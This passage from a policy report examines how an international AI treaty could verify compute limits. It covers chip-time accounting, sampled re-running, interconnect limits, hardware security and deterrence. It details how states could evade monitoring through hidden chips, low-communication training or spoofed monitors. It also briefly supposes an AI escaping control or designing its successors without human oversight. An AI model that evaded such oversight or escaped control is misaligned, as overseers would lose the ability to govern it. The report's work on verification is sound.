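The parties to a treaty can respond by lowering its thresholds, but each reduction requires inspectors to find and monitor smaller clusters. To keep pace with threefold annual progress, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than two after two years and to about half a chip after three.

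### Would restrictions on research help?

The alternative is to slow the progress itself. The strictest draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training that could avoid monitoring, and on AI chips and how to make them. Officials would classify this research as either "controlled", which scientists could continue under supervision, or prohibited, which members couldn't fund, publish or teach. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

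Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check the code of every monitored training run. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

American nuclear law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946, information on designing atomic weapons has been secret from the moment anyone creates it, even at a private company. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the constitutionality of this is unsettled. AI research would also be harder to contain, because companies and universities around the world have been publishing it for years.

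Barnett describes several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states that won't open their military data centres may not open classified research programmes either. AI systems could also do the research themselves, in which case interviews with human scientists would miss much of it. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't make people forget a published method.

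Research restrictions seem more useful for gaining time than for making a threshold permanent. If they slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the ten months in the strictest draft would become a little over two years, and Miotti and colleagues' five and a half years would become nearly 15. The benefit is large, but it depends on controlling ideas, which are much harder to count than chips. The ban on distributed-training research could also make it harder for verifiers to know what a violator can do, because much of the public evidence comes from that research.

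### Does this end in control of all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that trying to control AI ends in controlling all computing. Parts of the strictest draft partly support this worry. Its definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. Members would also need approval to sell non-member countries any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, a category much wider than AI chips.

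At 16 H100s, however, the rules would hardly affect ordinary users. A few old games consoles would fall far below the limit, and Rahman notes that research workstations with four to eight graphics chips, standard eight-chip AI servers and film-rendering farms all fall below the memory limit. People could keep using existing AI services. Under the draft, governments should make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but they wouldn't have to register every chip.

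Universities and small companies would bear more of the burden, since many would have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, and Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for those who move early. But some users keep their computers on site to protect confidential data, and inspectors might need to see parts of their work. Cameras used only to check whether chips have moved would be much less intrusive than inspectors who rerun a company's computations.

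Scher and colleagues also admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the current course is more dangerous, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligent AI. That comparison will convince only readers who think superintelligence is likely without a treaty. They suggest limiting the new powers to narrow purposes, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent, but the draft leaves most of these protections to be worked out.

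Mueller's objection becomes stronger as training methods improve. The Pluralis-8B run already relied mostly on consumer graphics chips, though the model was small. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a project that gathered enough consumer hardware for a large run, but they warn that monitoring such hardware would seriously threaten privacy. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after four years the equivalent of today's 16-chip limit would be a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a high-end gaming computer. Governments would then have to inspect home computers or accept that the registration threshold no longer worked. Scher and colleagues doubt that such inspections are possible and say they would be morally undesirable.

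## Could a state misuse chips it has declared?

A state probably could misuse declared chips today. Baker and colleagues warn that verifiers can't yet rely on technical methods for checking what chips are doing. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and watch the doors, but chips do the same basic arithmetic whether they are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The owner also controls the building and the software, and may have altered the hardware.

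Running an existing model (inference) stays legal under the strictest draft, so verifiers have to tell inference from training. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways a chip owner can satisfy them. The owner can show that a group of chips could not have been used in a large training run, for example because the group had no fast links to other chips, or that the chips were running something else.

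### Accounting for chip-time

An owner can show that chips were busy with something else by accounting for their time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000. If the owner can prove what the chips did for more than 271,000 chip-days, too few remain for the run. But an owner who leaves 5% unexplained every month accumulates enough spare time for the same run over two months.

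Even an honest declaration can leave out some computation. To save memory during training, chips often repeat a calculation instead of storing its result, and an owner may not count the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an owner who declares 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times the limit in the strictest draft. Baker and colleagues would compare the declared work with power readings and with an estimate of how efficiently the chips could have done it. If a state's software were more efficient than the verifiers believed possible, the state would have spare chip-time they didn't know about.

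### Re-running a sample of the work

Records of how declared chips are used are useful only if verifiers can check them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The chip's owner would also keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. Baker and colleagues extend the idea to other kinds of AI work.

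Shavit's saved copies come from the owner's own chips, which a state may have tampered with. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore collects the evidence outside the chips, from the cables that connect them to the rest of the world:

1. A simple device on the cable computes hashes of everything that passes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change.
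2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
4. The owner loads the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre, where computers supplied by each side and by a third party repeat the work.
5. If all the computers agree, a brief verdict leaves the room. Disagreement leads to an investigation.

An owner who can't produce data that match a hash fails the check. The verifier also withholds the declared result from the machines that repeat the work, so a tampered machine can't copy it.

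Verifiers need to repeat very little of the recorded work. Suppose each record covers one eight-chip server for one hour, and a state enters false records to hide a training run. If a fraction f of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/f checks. In the data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 10²⁴ FLOP run makes 9.7% of the month's records false, so checking 30 of the 900,000 records is enough.

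The next table gives the number of checks a month needed for the same 95% chance, for three sizes of run and three numbers of declared chips. The dash marks a run that 10,000 chips couldn't finish in a month.

| Size of hidden run | 10,000 H100s | 1 million H100s | 20.2 million H100s (world stock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3,100 | 310,000 | 6.3 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 | 3,100 | 63,000 |
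| 10²⁶ FLOP | – | 30 | 620 |

The number of checks needed grows with the industry, because a treaty forbids a fixed number of FLOP, which is a smaller share of a larger stock of chips. The claim in the system overview that the number of checks doesn't depend on how many chips there are is true for a violation that takes up a fixed share of them. The work would still be manageable, since repeating 63,000 records a month would keep about 700 H100s busy, or 7,000 if the trusted machines were ten times slower. A violator gains nothing by training more slowly, because the number of false records stays the same and so does the chance that a steady rate of checks will hit one.

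False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. If a fault caused one honest record in 10,000 to fail, 63,000 checks a month would produce about six false alarms, while a state hiding a 10²⁴ FLOP run would cause three real ones on average. Verification would therefore rely every month on an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating, which the system overview still lacks.

A repeated calculation also has to give the same answer, but chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The system overview proposes that the owner record the settings that determine this order, including how many requests the chips processed together. Its author has exactly reproduced the output of a model with 4 billion weights, but doing this for every program in a large data centre would be much harder. Training is harder to repeat than inference, because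 each step depends on all the earlier ones. In the discussion below the draft, the author suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until the checks on training are ready.

Re-running a calculation also exposes valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think model weights and code could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, might remove the need to put the weights and code on anyone else's computer. The existing method cited in the system overview takes about 13 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the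 rules.

### Judging work by power and traffic

Verification would expose less confidential information if verifiers could identify training from the outside, by measuring how much electricity the chips use or how much data they exchange. These measurements often differ between training and inference, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise one as the other with a loss of perhaps 20% in efficiency, which it could easily tolerate.

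They suggest a more robust version, in which inspectors read the code of an approved job and watch it run while recording its power use and traffic. Afterwards, the inspectors monitor only these measurements and recheck the code if the pattern changes. They must be sure they saw the real code the first time, and they must return after every major software update. Developers update their software often.

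Inspectors could continuously read all the code. This needs no new technology, but the government must be willing to let foreigners see the code. Scher and colleagues would begin with continuous physical access for inspectors and reduce the number of inspections once tamper-resistant chips could do part of the verification.

### Limiting the links between chips

An owner could also make large training runs impractical by cutting the fast connections between groups of chips. Copies of a model have to share what they learn during training, whereas copies that serve customers have no need to communicate. Scher and Thiergart would put chips in "pods" of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. They estimate the difference in traffic from Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights:

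- **Training.** 405 billion weights × 2 bytes ≈ 810 gigabytes to send at every step. With a step every 6.2 seconds, a pod sends about 131 gigabytes per second and receives as much.
- **Inference.** A pod reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits each, that is 85 kilobytes per second.

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator sends updates a hundredth as often and compresses them a hundredfold, which cuts the required traffic to 13.1 megabytes per second. They propose a limit of about a hundredth of that, 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second, so that even this training would take 100 times as long.

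Covenant-72B, the largest model known to have been trained over the internet, is a check on this figure. Each participant sent about 2 gigabytes after 20 minutes of computing. A pod of 128 H100s would do the same computing in about three minutes, then need four and a half hours to send the update under the proposed limit. That makes training about 95 times slower, close to what Scher and Thiergart intended. But Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, and experiments with much smaller models have used 500. With 500 steps between updates, training would be only about six times slower, if the model still learned well, so the limit may have to be much lower.

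Verifiers could install network equipment with a visible switch between fast and slow settings, point cameras at it, and enclose each pod in metal to block radio signals. They wouldn't need to see any code, weights or data. Some legitimate work needs the fast setting, because loading Llama 3.1 through the slow link would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a fast transfer about every 48 hours.

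State-level resources matter less for checks on how chips are connected than for power readings. To get around a missing cable, a state would have to add a hidden link or alter the switch, and inspectors can look for both. However, it could reconnect the chips quickly if it decided to leave the treaty.

The limits work much better for a high training threshold than for a low one. By the chip-day figure used earlier, a pod of 128 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without any outside communication, but would need more than 600 years to reach 10²⁷. Even if the limits slowed training a hundredfold, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could still train as fast as 1,000 unrestricted ones. It could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month, but would need about 80 years for 10²⁷. The strictest draft would have to require smaller pods or combine the limits with re-running.

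### The 2026 prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real chips, in a project Scher supervised for MIRI's technical governance team. They rented two machines, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, and joined them with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each machine recorded the traffic every 15 seconds.

They trained two language models in the ordinary way, one of them a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token. They also generated text, images and short videos as examples of work the ban would allow. To imitate a violator, they trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, the low-communication method, with one exchange every 500 steps.

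| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video generation | Below 1 megabyte per second, with long pauses |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set a traffic alarm at 1 megabyte per second. All the legal work stayed below that rate once the models had loaded, and both kinds of training set off the alarm. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to see.

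The result is encouraging for images and video, which Scher and Thiergart had worried would need too much bandwidth. It is weaker evidence that the limit would work against a skilled violator, because this DiLoCo run didn't compress its updates. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run would have taken about 80 minutes. If the DiLoCo run took as long, its average traffic was about 20 megabytes per second, and compression like Covenant-72B's would have brought that well below the limit. Larger models have more to send, so a test on four chips can't show whether the same would be true in a real data centre.

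Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring program runs on the owner's machines. It could help a company that wants to build confidence, but a treaty would need the limit to be built into hardware that the verifiers trust.

They also estimate that 72 modern chips serving a large model may exchange about 1.4 megabytes of text per second, 11 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 for 128 chips. Faster chips serve more customers, so the owner will keep asking for a higher limit. Meanwhile, better training methods will give verifiers reasons to lower it.

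### The objection from reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that training needs a lot of communication. In reinforcement learning, however, much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at a task, which are ordinary inference. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer (2026) argues that a state could run these attempts on declared chips and update the weights on a small number of hidden ones. If 5% of its chips were hidden, training might continue almost as efficiently as before. Clymer concludes that the existing prototypes would probably not prevent this.

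It is hard to rule out that a state has hidden 5% of its chips. Clymer cites a median error of 15% in intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment, though chips may be easier to count. But for a large country, hiding 5% is already a serious violation. Chinese owners had about 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is 56,000, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months without using any declared chips. The objection therefore matters most for states with fewer hidden chips and for projects well above the thresholds.

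Clymer thinks that any one of three stronger measures would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms:

- **Account for more than 95% of the computation or memory in declared data centres.** The unexplained remainder would then add little to what the hidden chips could do.
- **Wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.** The verifier fills the memory with random data and demands pieces of it back at short notice, which shows that nothing else is stored there. At 100 kilobytes per second, even a small model of 3 gigabytes takes more than eight hours to arrive, so each wipe would erase it before it was complete.
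- **Re-run outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the data could be something else.** A state could then get very few of the attempts out of the declared data centre.

None of these methods was ready when Clymer wrote. Re-running in current prototypes leaves about 1% unexplained, which is a hundred times too much, although exact reproduction would fix this if it worked for large models. The system overview estimates that filling a whole pod's fast memory takes tens of minutes and filling its storage drives takes hours, so wiping everything every few minutes looks infeasible for now. Clymer later added that memory checks and re-running were probably workable at short notice, and expected prototypes within a few months.

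Clymer estimates that a violator would need at least a year to find algorithms that got around any of the three. That could be enough time to install better safeguards, but the estimate assumes that AI isn't doing the research. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of it, so a government shouldn't count on having the full year.

### Why designers put security outside the chip

The AI chip itself is the obvious place for a monitor, because every operation runs on it. Some NVIDIA chips already have confidential computing, a feature that keeps data private and can prove which program is running. Harack and colleagues think this feature could speed up verification. But verifiers would have to trust a chip that a rival state has owned for years and perhaps helped to make.

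Inspectors can't establish that a declared chip is free of tampering just by examining it. Advanced chips are among the most complex objects ever made, and Harack and colleagues note that any method of examining one completely would probably destroy it. The system overview cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which left its layout intact and was almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

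A middle course is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, the separate security processor that Scher and Thiergart also suggest for location checks. It sits next to the AI chip in a case that reveals tampering or destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop the chip when a licence from the regulator runs out. Verifiers could update the rules remotely, and if the case were secure, they wouldn't need to know where the chip was. FlexHEG would work against a state only if the case held and nobody had planted a weakness in the processor. A simple processor is easier to check than an AI chip, though, and it doesn't need the most advanced factories.

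Devices further from the chip can be simpler still. Harack and colleagues think some could be ready after several months of concentrated work, and that older factories could make them with both sides watching. The design in the system overview relies on parts with no computing in them, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres. The splitter copies a light signal, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. Simple devices like these can show what entered or left a group of chips, but interpreting that data takes powerful computers that need access to both sides' secrets.

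Harack and colleagues would do that work in a neutral data centre that the parties built, guarded and inspected together. The system overview would instead put a sealed room in each declared facility, so that secret data never left the building. A single neutral site would be easier to guard against leaks than many sealed rooms, but the owner would have to send its secret data there.

People have to inspect the equipment, because seals, cameras and secret keys may all fail against a state that has had years to practise defeating copies of them. Inspectors can check that every cable passes through a monitor and that nobody has swapped a device since the last visit. They also make up for immature technology, so Scher and Thiergart think a treaty could begin before better tools exist.

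### Six layers

Because any of these methods could fail, Baker and colleagues would use several that fail for different reasons. They describe six largely independent layers:

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Most detailed view | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
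| Network taps | Devices compare data sent between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters check total use, and secure chips re-run samples | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers and better estimates of chip efficiency |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Needs little new technology | Few or loyal accomplices may stay silent |
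| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Needs little new technology | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | One state can do it alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think any one of the six layers, if complete, could eventually verify compliance by itself. The three that rely on people could start soonest, and the three that rely on equipment need more research and hostile testing.

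Network taps and analog sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse the evidence, so a state that compromised those computers could defeat both layers at once. The layers that rely on people can help, because tampering requires extra accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

### Training runs split between cloud companies

A developer can violate the ban with chips it doesn't own by splitting a training run between several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist propose a way to catch this form of compute structuring. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, and that these companies know who their customers are and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator.

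Each company would first sort jobs by total operations, operations per second, and traffic between machines. A job above the thresholds for all three would count as training, and a job above one or two would count as possible training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, so that the parts of a divided run are still caught. If the law applied at 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist would set this threshold at 10²⁴.

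A second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that ran one after another could be stages of a single training run, as could jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough, the regulator investigates. A customer can add fake activity to make a job look different, but can't remove the operations that training needs. Seferis and Fist accept a lot of false alarms because few customers can afford a job of this size.

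The method fails if the parts can train almost independently and exchange very little data. Seferis and Fist thought in 2024 that a frontier run would be noticeable even if its traffic were cut a thousandfold. The Covenant-72B run has since cut traffic more than 4,000-fold. The regular timing of its updates might still reveal such a run, but nobody has tested the method on real cloud records. The method also assumes that developers want to finish within about 18 months, while Rahman thinks a secret run could reasonably take two years.

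Reports from cloud companies on the jobs they run seem promising as a check on private developers. A government, however, could order its own cloud companies to leave jobs out of their reports, though it would have more trouble hiding jobs on chips it rented abroad.

### Switching the chips off

If no other verification method is ready, a state can let inspectors verify that its declared chips are off, since even a very capable state can't train a model on chips without power. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year to arrange. Inspectors would disconnect the main supply and the backup generators, then use electricity readings or thermal images to confirm that the chips were off.

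The shutdown has to be nearly complete. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about 120 megawatts, based on the 1.2 kilowatts per chip implied by the earlier example of a 6-megawatt site. If it cut its consumption by 99%, it could still run 1,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect the chips rather than rely on the site's total power consumption, especially if ordinary servers in the same building had to stay on.

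Scher and Thiergart see a shutdown as a measure for emergencies or the transition to better methods, because AI may support essential services by then. It would suit the first weeks of a treaty, or a dispute over a failed check. A government could also shut down only the chips it was least willing to let inspectors examine, such as those in military data centres, and keep the rest running under supervision.

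## How much cheating must a regime catch, and how soon?

No combination of satellites, chip counts and inspectors would catch every violation, so the members of a treaty have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. The strictest standard is to detect any violation, while a looser one is to detect violations that matter, in time to respond. American officials called the looser standard "adequate" verification in the 1970s and "effective" verification from the 1980s. Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, explained in 1988 that the United States had to notice any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit.

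Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles achieved fairly high certainty, but only after years of negotiation over one narrow class of weapon. How much uncertainty states accept depends on how much a missed violation could harm them. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States thought chemical weapons were more useful in war, and took decades to agree on a ban because they first wanted a way to verify it. A government that expects advanced AI to decide wars will probably want at least as much assurance as states wanted for chemical weapons.

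### From kilograms to FLOP

The IAEA has put numbers on the looser standard. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material a state could make one bomb with, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is nearly ready for use, within three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel, and within a year if it needs further enrichment.

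These deadlines roughly follow the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. As the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* shows, the IAEA's definition leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb. The agency can accept slower detection in a country where it has concluded that nothing is undeclared.

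Chips have no fixed significant quantity, because any number of them can complete any training run if they have long enough. The quantity and the deadline depend on each other. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so N chips reach a total of C FLOP in

t = C ÷ (N × 3.4 × 10¹⁹) days

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
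| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Dispersing the chips over slow connections would lengthen all of these times. Verifiers have to notice the run, confirm it and stop it within the time available. If those steps took two months in total, the regime could tolerate a hidden stock of about 49,000 H100s to stop a run before 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 490 to stop it before 10²⁴.

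Under the strictest draft treaty, a suspected government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons ban allows. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining state can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the coalition's decision. Even if the coalition decided immediately, the process would take six days. In that time, 1,000 H100s would perform a fifth of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, and 100,000 would perform 20 times the limit.

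Scher and colleagues would also let a government request an inspection without waiting for an explanation, which could cut the delay to little more than a day. In that time, the 100,000 chips would still do more than three times the computation the limit allows. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs either continuous monitoring of declared data centres of that size or physical restrictions that slow training in them.

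A run just above that limit may not be significant in Nitze's sense, though, because many published models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. The low limit also gives inspectors time to find a run before it produces a dangerous model. If the danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach it, and weekly checks followed by the six-day procedure could expose the run before it reached half that size.

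The IAEA makes a similar distinction. Taking one kilogram of plutonium breaks the rules, but the agency designs its inspections to catch the loss of eight. An AI treaty could likewise forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and design its detection around 10²⁶. That hundredfold margin would shrink as training methods improved, and if they improved threefold a year, it would be gone in a little over four years.

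Hidden chips are harder to detect because inspectors can't schedule visits to a site they don't know about. How soon they find the chips then depends on when a clue turns up, which took ten years or more in the Soviet, Iraqi and Iranian cases.

### Why late detection may be useless

Inspectors can't confirm that a state has given up every copy of a model, although they can weigh the plutonium it gives up. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies, because developers run the model on many groups of chips at once and regularly save its weights in case of a breakdown. Someone could also have removed a copy before the inspectors arrived.

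Even tamper-proof records of the whole run might not prove that no copy of the weights survives, since an attacker can sometimes work out the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer is in the best position to do this. Even an innocent government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted the weights.

If the model were dangerous, the coalition would have to control its use, which Barnett considers substantially harder than restricting training. Even a large model can run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters far below the present registration threshold. They would also have to watch the developer indefinitely for signs that someone was copying the weights. A model that could automate AI research would be especially worrying because a state could use it to find more efficient training methods without another large run.

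A regime has to stop a secret run before the model becomes dangerous, which may be before the run's planned end. The saved weights from an unfinished run are a working model, so a project that planned 10²⁷ FLOP and lost its chips a tenth of the way through would still have a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

Late detection can still prevent a second, larger run, give other countries time to prepare their defences, and lead to a punishment that discourages imitators. It is good enough when the finished model is no better than those already in circulation. But if one secret model could shift the balance of power, punishment afterwards would be a poor substitute for stopping the run.

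### When would the risk deter a state?

A regime doesn't have to catch every violator if the risk puts most of them off. Parshall's rule for when cheating pays comes from weighing the gain against the penalty. Suppose a successful violation is worth G to a government, getting caught costs it S, and the chance of getting caught is p. On average, cheating brings it

(1 − p) × G − p × S

This is negative, and the government does better by complying, when

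p > G ÷ (G + S)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, the verifiers need a better than even chance of detection. The result changes greatly with the government's beliefs about AI. Here are two cases with invented values:

- **The government expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power.** It values success at nine times the penalty, so G = 9 and S = 1. The verifiers need a detection probability above 9 ÷ 10 = 90%.
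- **The government expects the same benefits but also fears its own model.** It sees a 10% chance that the model escapes control and causes a loss of 80. The gain falls to 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 80 = 0.1, and the verifiers need only 0.1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9%.

If the government in the second case put the risk at 11%, it would expect to lose by cheating even if nobody was looking. If it put the risk at 5%, verifiers would need an 82% chance of catching it to deter it. A modest chance of detection therefore deters only governments that already take the danger seriously or expect little from success.

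The strictest draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The easiest run to detect in Parshall's calculations is one of 10²⁷ FLOP spread across 12 large sites. Twenty random visits a year would have about a 50% chance of finding one of those sites within two years. That chance would easily deter the government in the second case, but not the one in the first. Inspectors would have a better chance with good intelligence, and other safeguards would raise it further.

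The size of G is disputed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the claim that a country with sole possession of powerful AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every area and stay in that position indefinitely. To do so, it would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a tolerable level, which would require several demanding technical feats. A country with a superior model might therefore still fear its rivals' nuclear weapons. But a government acts on its beliefs when deciding whether to cheat, so exaggerated hopes for AI would make it as hard to deter as accurate ones.

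Governments that sign a treaty might fear AI more than those that don't, since that fear is the main reason to sign. But some could sign to slow down a rival, or trust their own engineers to control a model they would consider too dangerous in foreign hands. The treaty would have to deter those governments too.

The penalty is also uncertain, because a violator can hope that nobody will act on the evidence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues in a paper sceptical of arms control that Washington is typically reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the gain from cheating equals the full penalty, but a violator sees only a one-in-four chance that anyone will impose that penalty, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 50% to 80%.

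The formula also assumes that a violator who gets caught loses the model. If detection always comes after the run, the violator keeps the benefit and incurs the penalty, so cheating brings G − p × S on average. Deterrence then requires p > G ÷ S, which is impossible unless the penalty exceeds the gain. In the first case above, detection this late would not deter cheating even if it were certain.

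### What would follow an alarm?

Under the strictest draft, the coalition's Executive Council can respond to a violation by adding monitoring, making the violator surrender chips, or calling for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on a training project, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and say that, except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

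This procedure has a serious gap when the suspect is the United States or China. Either could use its veto to block a challenge inspection on its own territory, and probably also a formal finding against itself. The draft gives both countries all the coalition's monitoring data so that each can reach its own conclusions, but the coalition as a whole might never reach a conclusion.

A state can take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden attempt to develop superintelligence. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Under the draft, other members should not treat a justified attack as a provocation. A nuclear power is unlikely to see a foreign strike on its data centres that way. Scher and colleagues' precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges,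 the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, all against countries without nuclear weapons.

The draft tries to slow an open breach. A state must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that time must hand over or disable its registered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A state determined to build a forbidden model could ignore both rules. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Destroying the chips and the factories could make a breakout take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

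Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the three expect great powers to fear a rival's superintelligence enough to prevent it by force. A state would first covertly sabotage the rival's training runs, and could then attack its data centres or power supply. A state that violated a ban would therefore risk losing its project as well as being penalised.

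MAIM still depends on verification, because nobody can sabotage a project in time without knowing about it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MAIM assumes states can monitor a rival's progress towards a dangerous level and interrupt it in time. Spreading a project across many sites makes both steps harder. If saboteurs disabled ten of 20 equal sites, a run that could tolerate the loss would continue at about half speed. The large declared facilities that a treaty requires are much easier to watch and disable.

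*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to a race but expects it to slow AI progress, not halt it permanently. The paper also warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Other critics doubt that states would act at all. Wildeford is sceptical of the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* describes one reason critics give, that governments may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that races ahead. The reply is that security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. That may be true of an obvious attempt to build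 superintelligence, but a secret run at a few times the legal limit gives governments much less reason to risk a war.

False alarms make an aggressive response more dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival cheats in a given year, and that the regime raises an alarm in 90% of years with cheating and 10% of years without:

- **Real alarms:** 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of years
- **False alarms:** 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of years

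About two alarms in three would be false. If the verifiers had a second, independent test with the same error rates and acted only when both tests gave an alarm, about four alarms in five would be real. But the second test takes time, and a violator with 100,000 H100s may need only a few more days to finish. Verifiers can partly avoid this tradeoff if their first response is quick and easy to reverse, such as disconnecting the suspected chips while inspectors check them.

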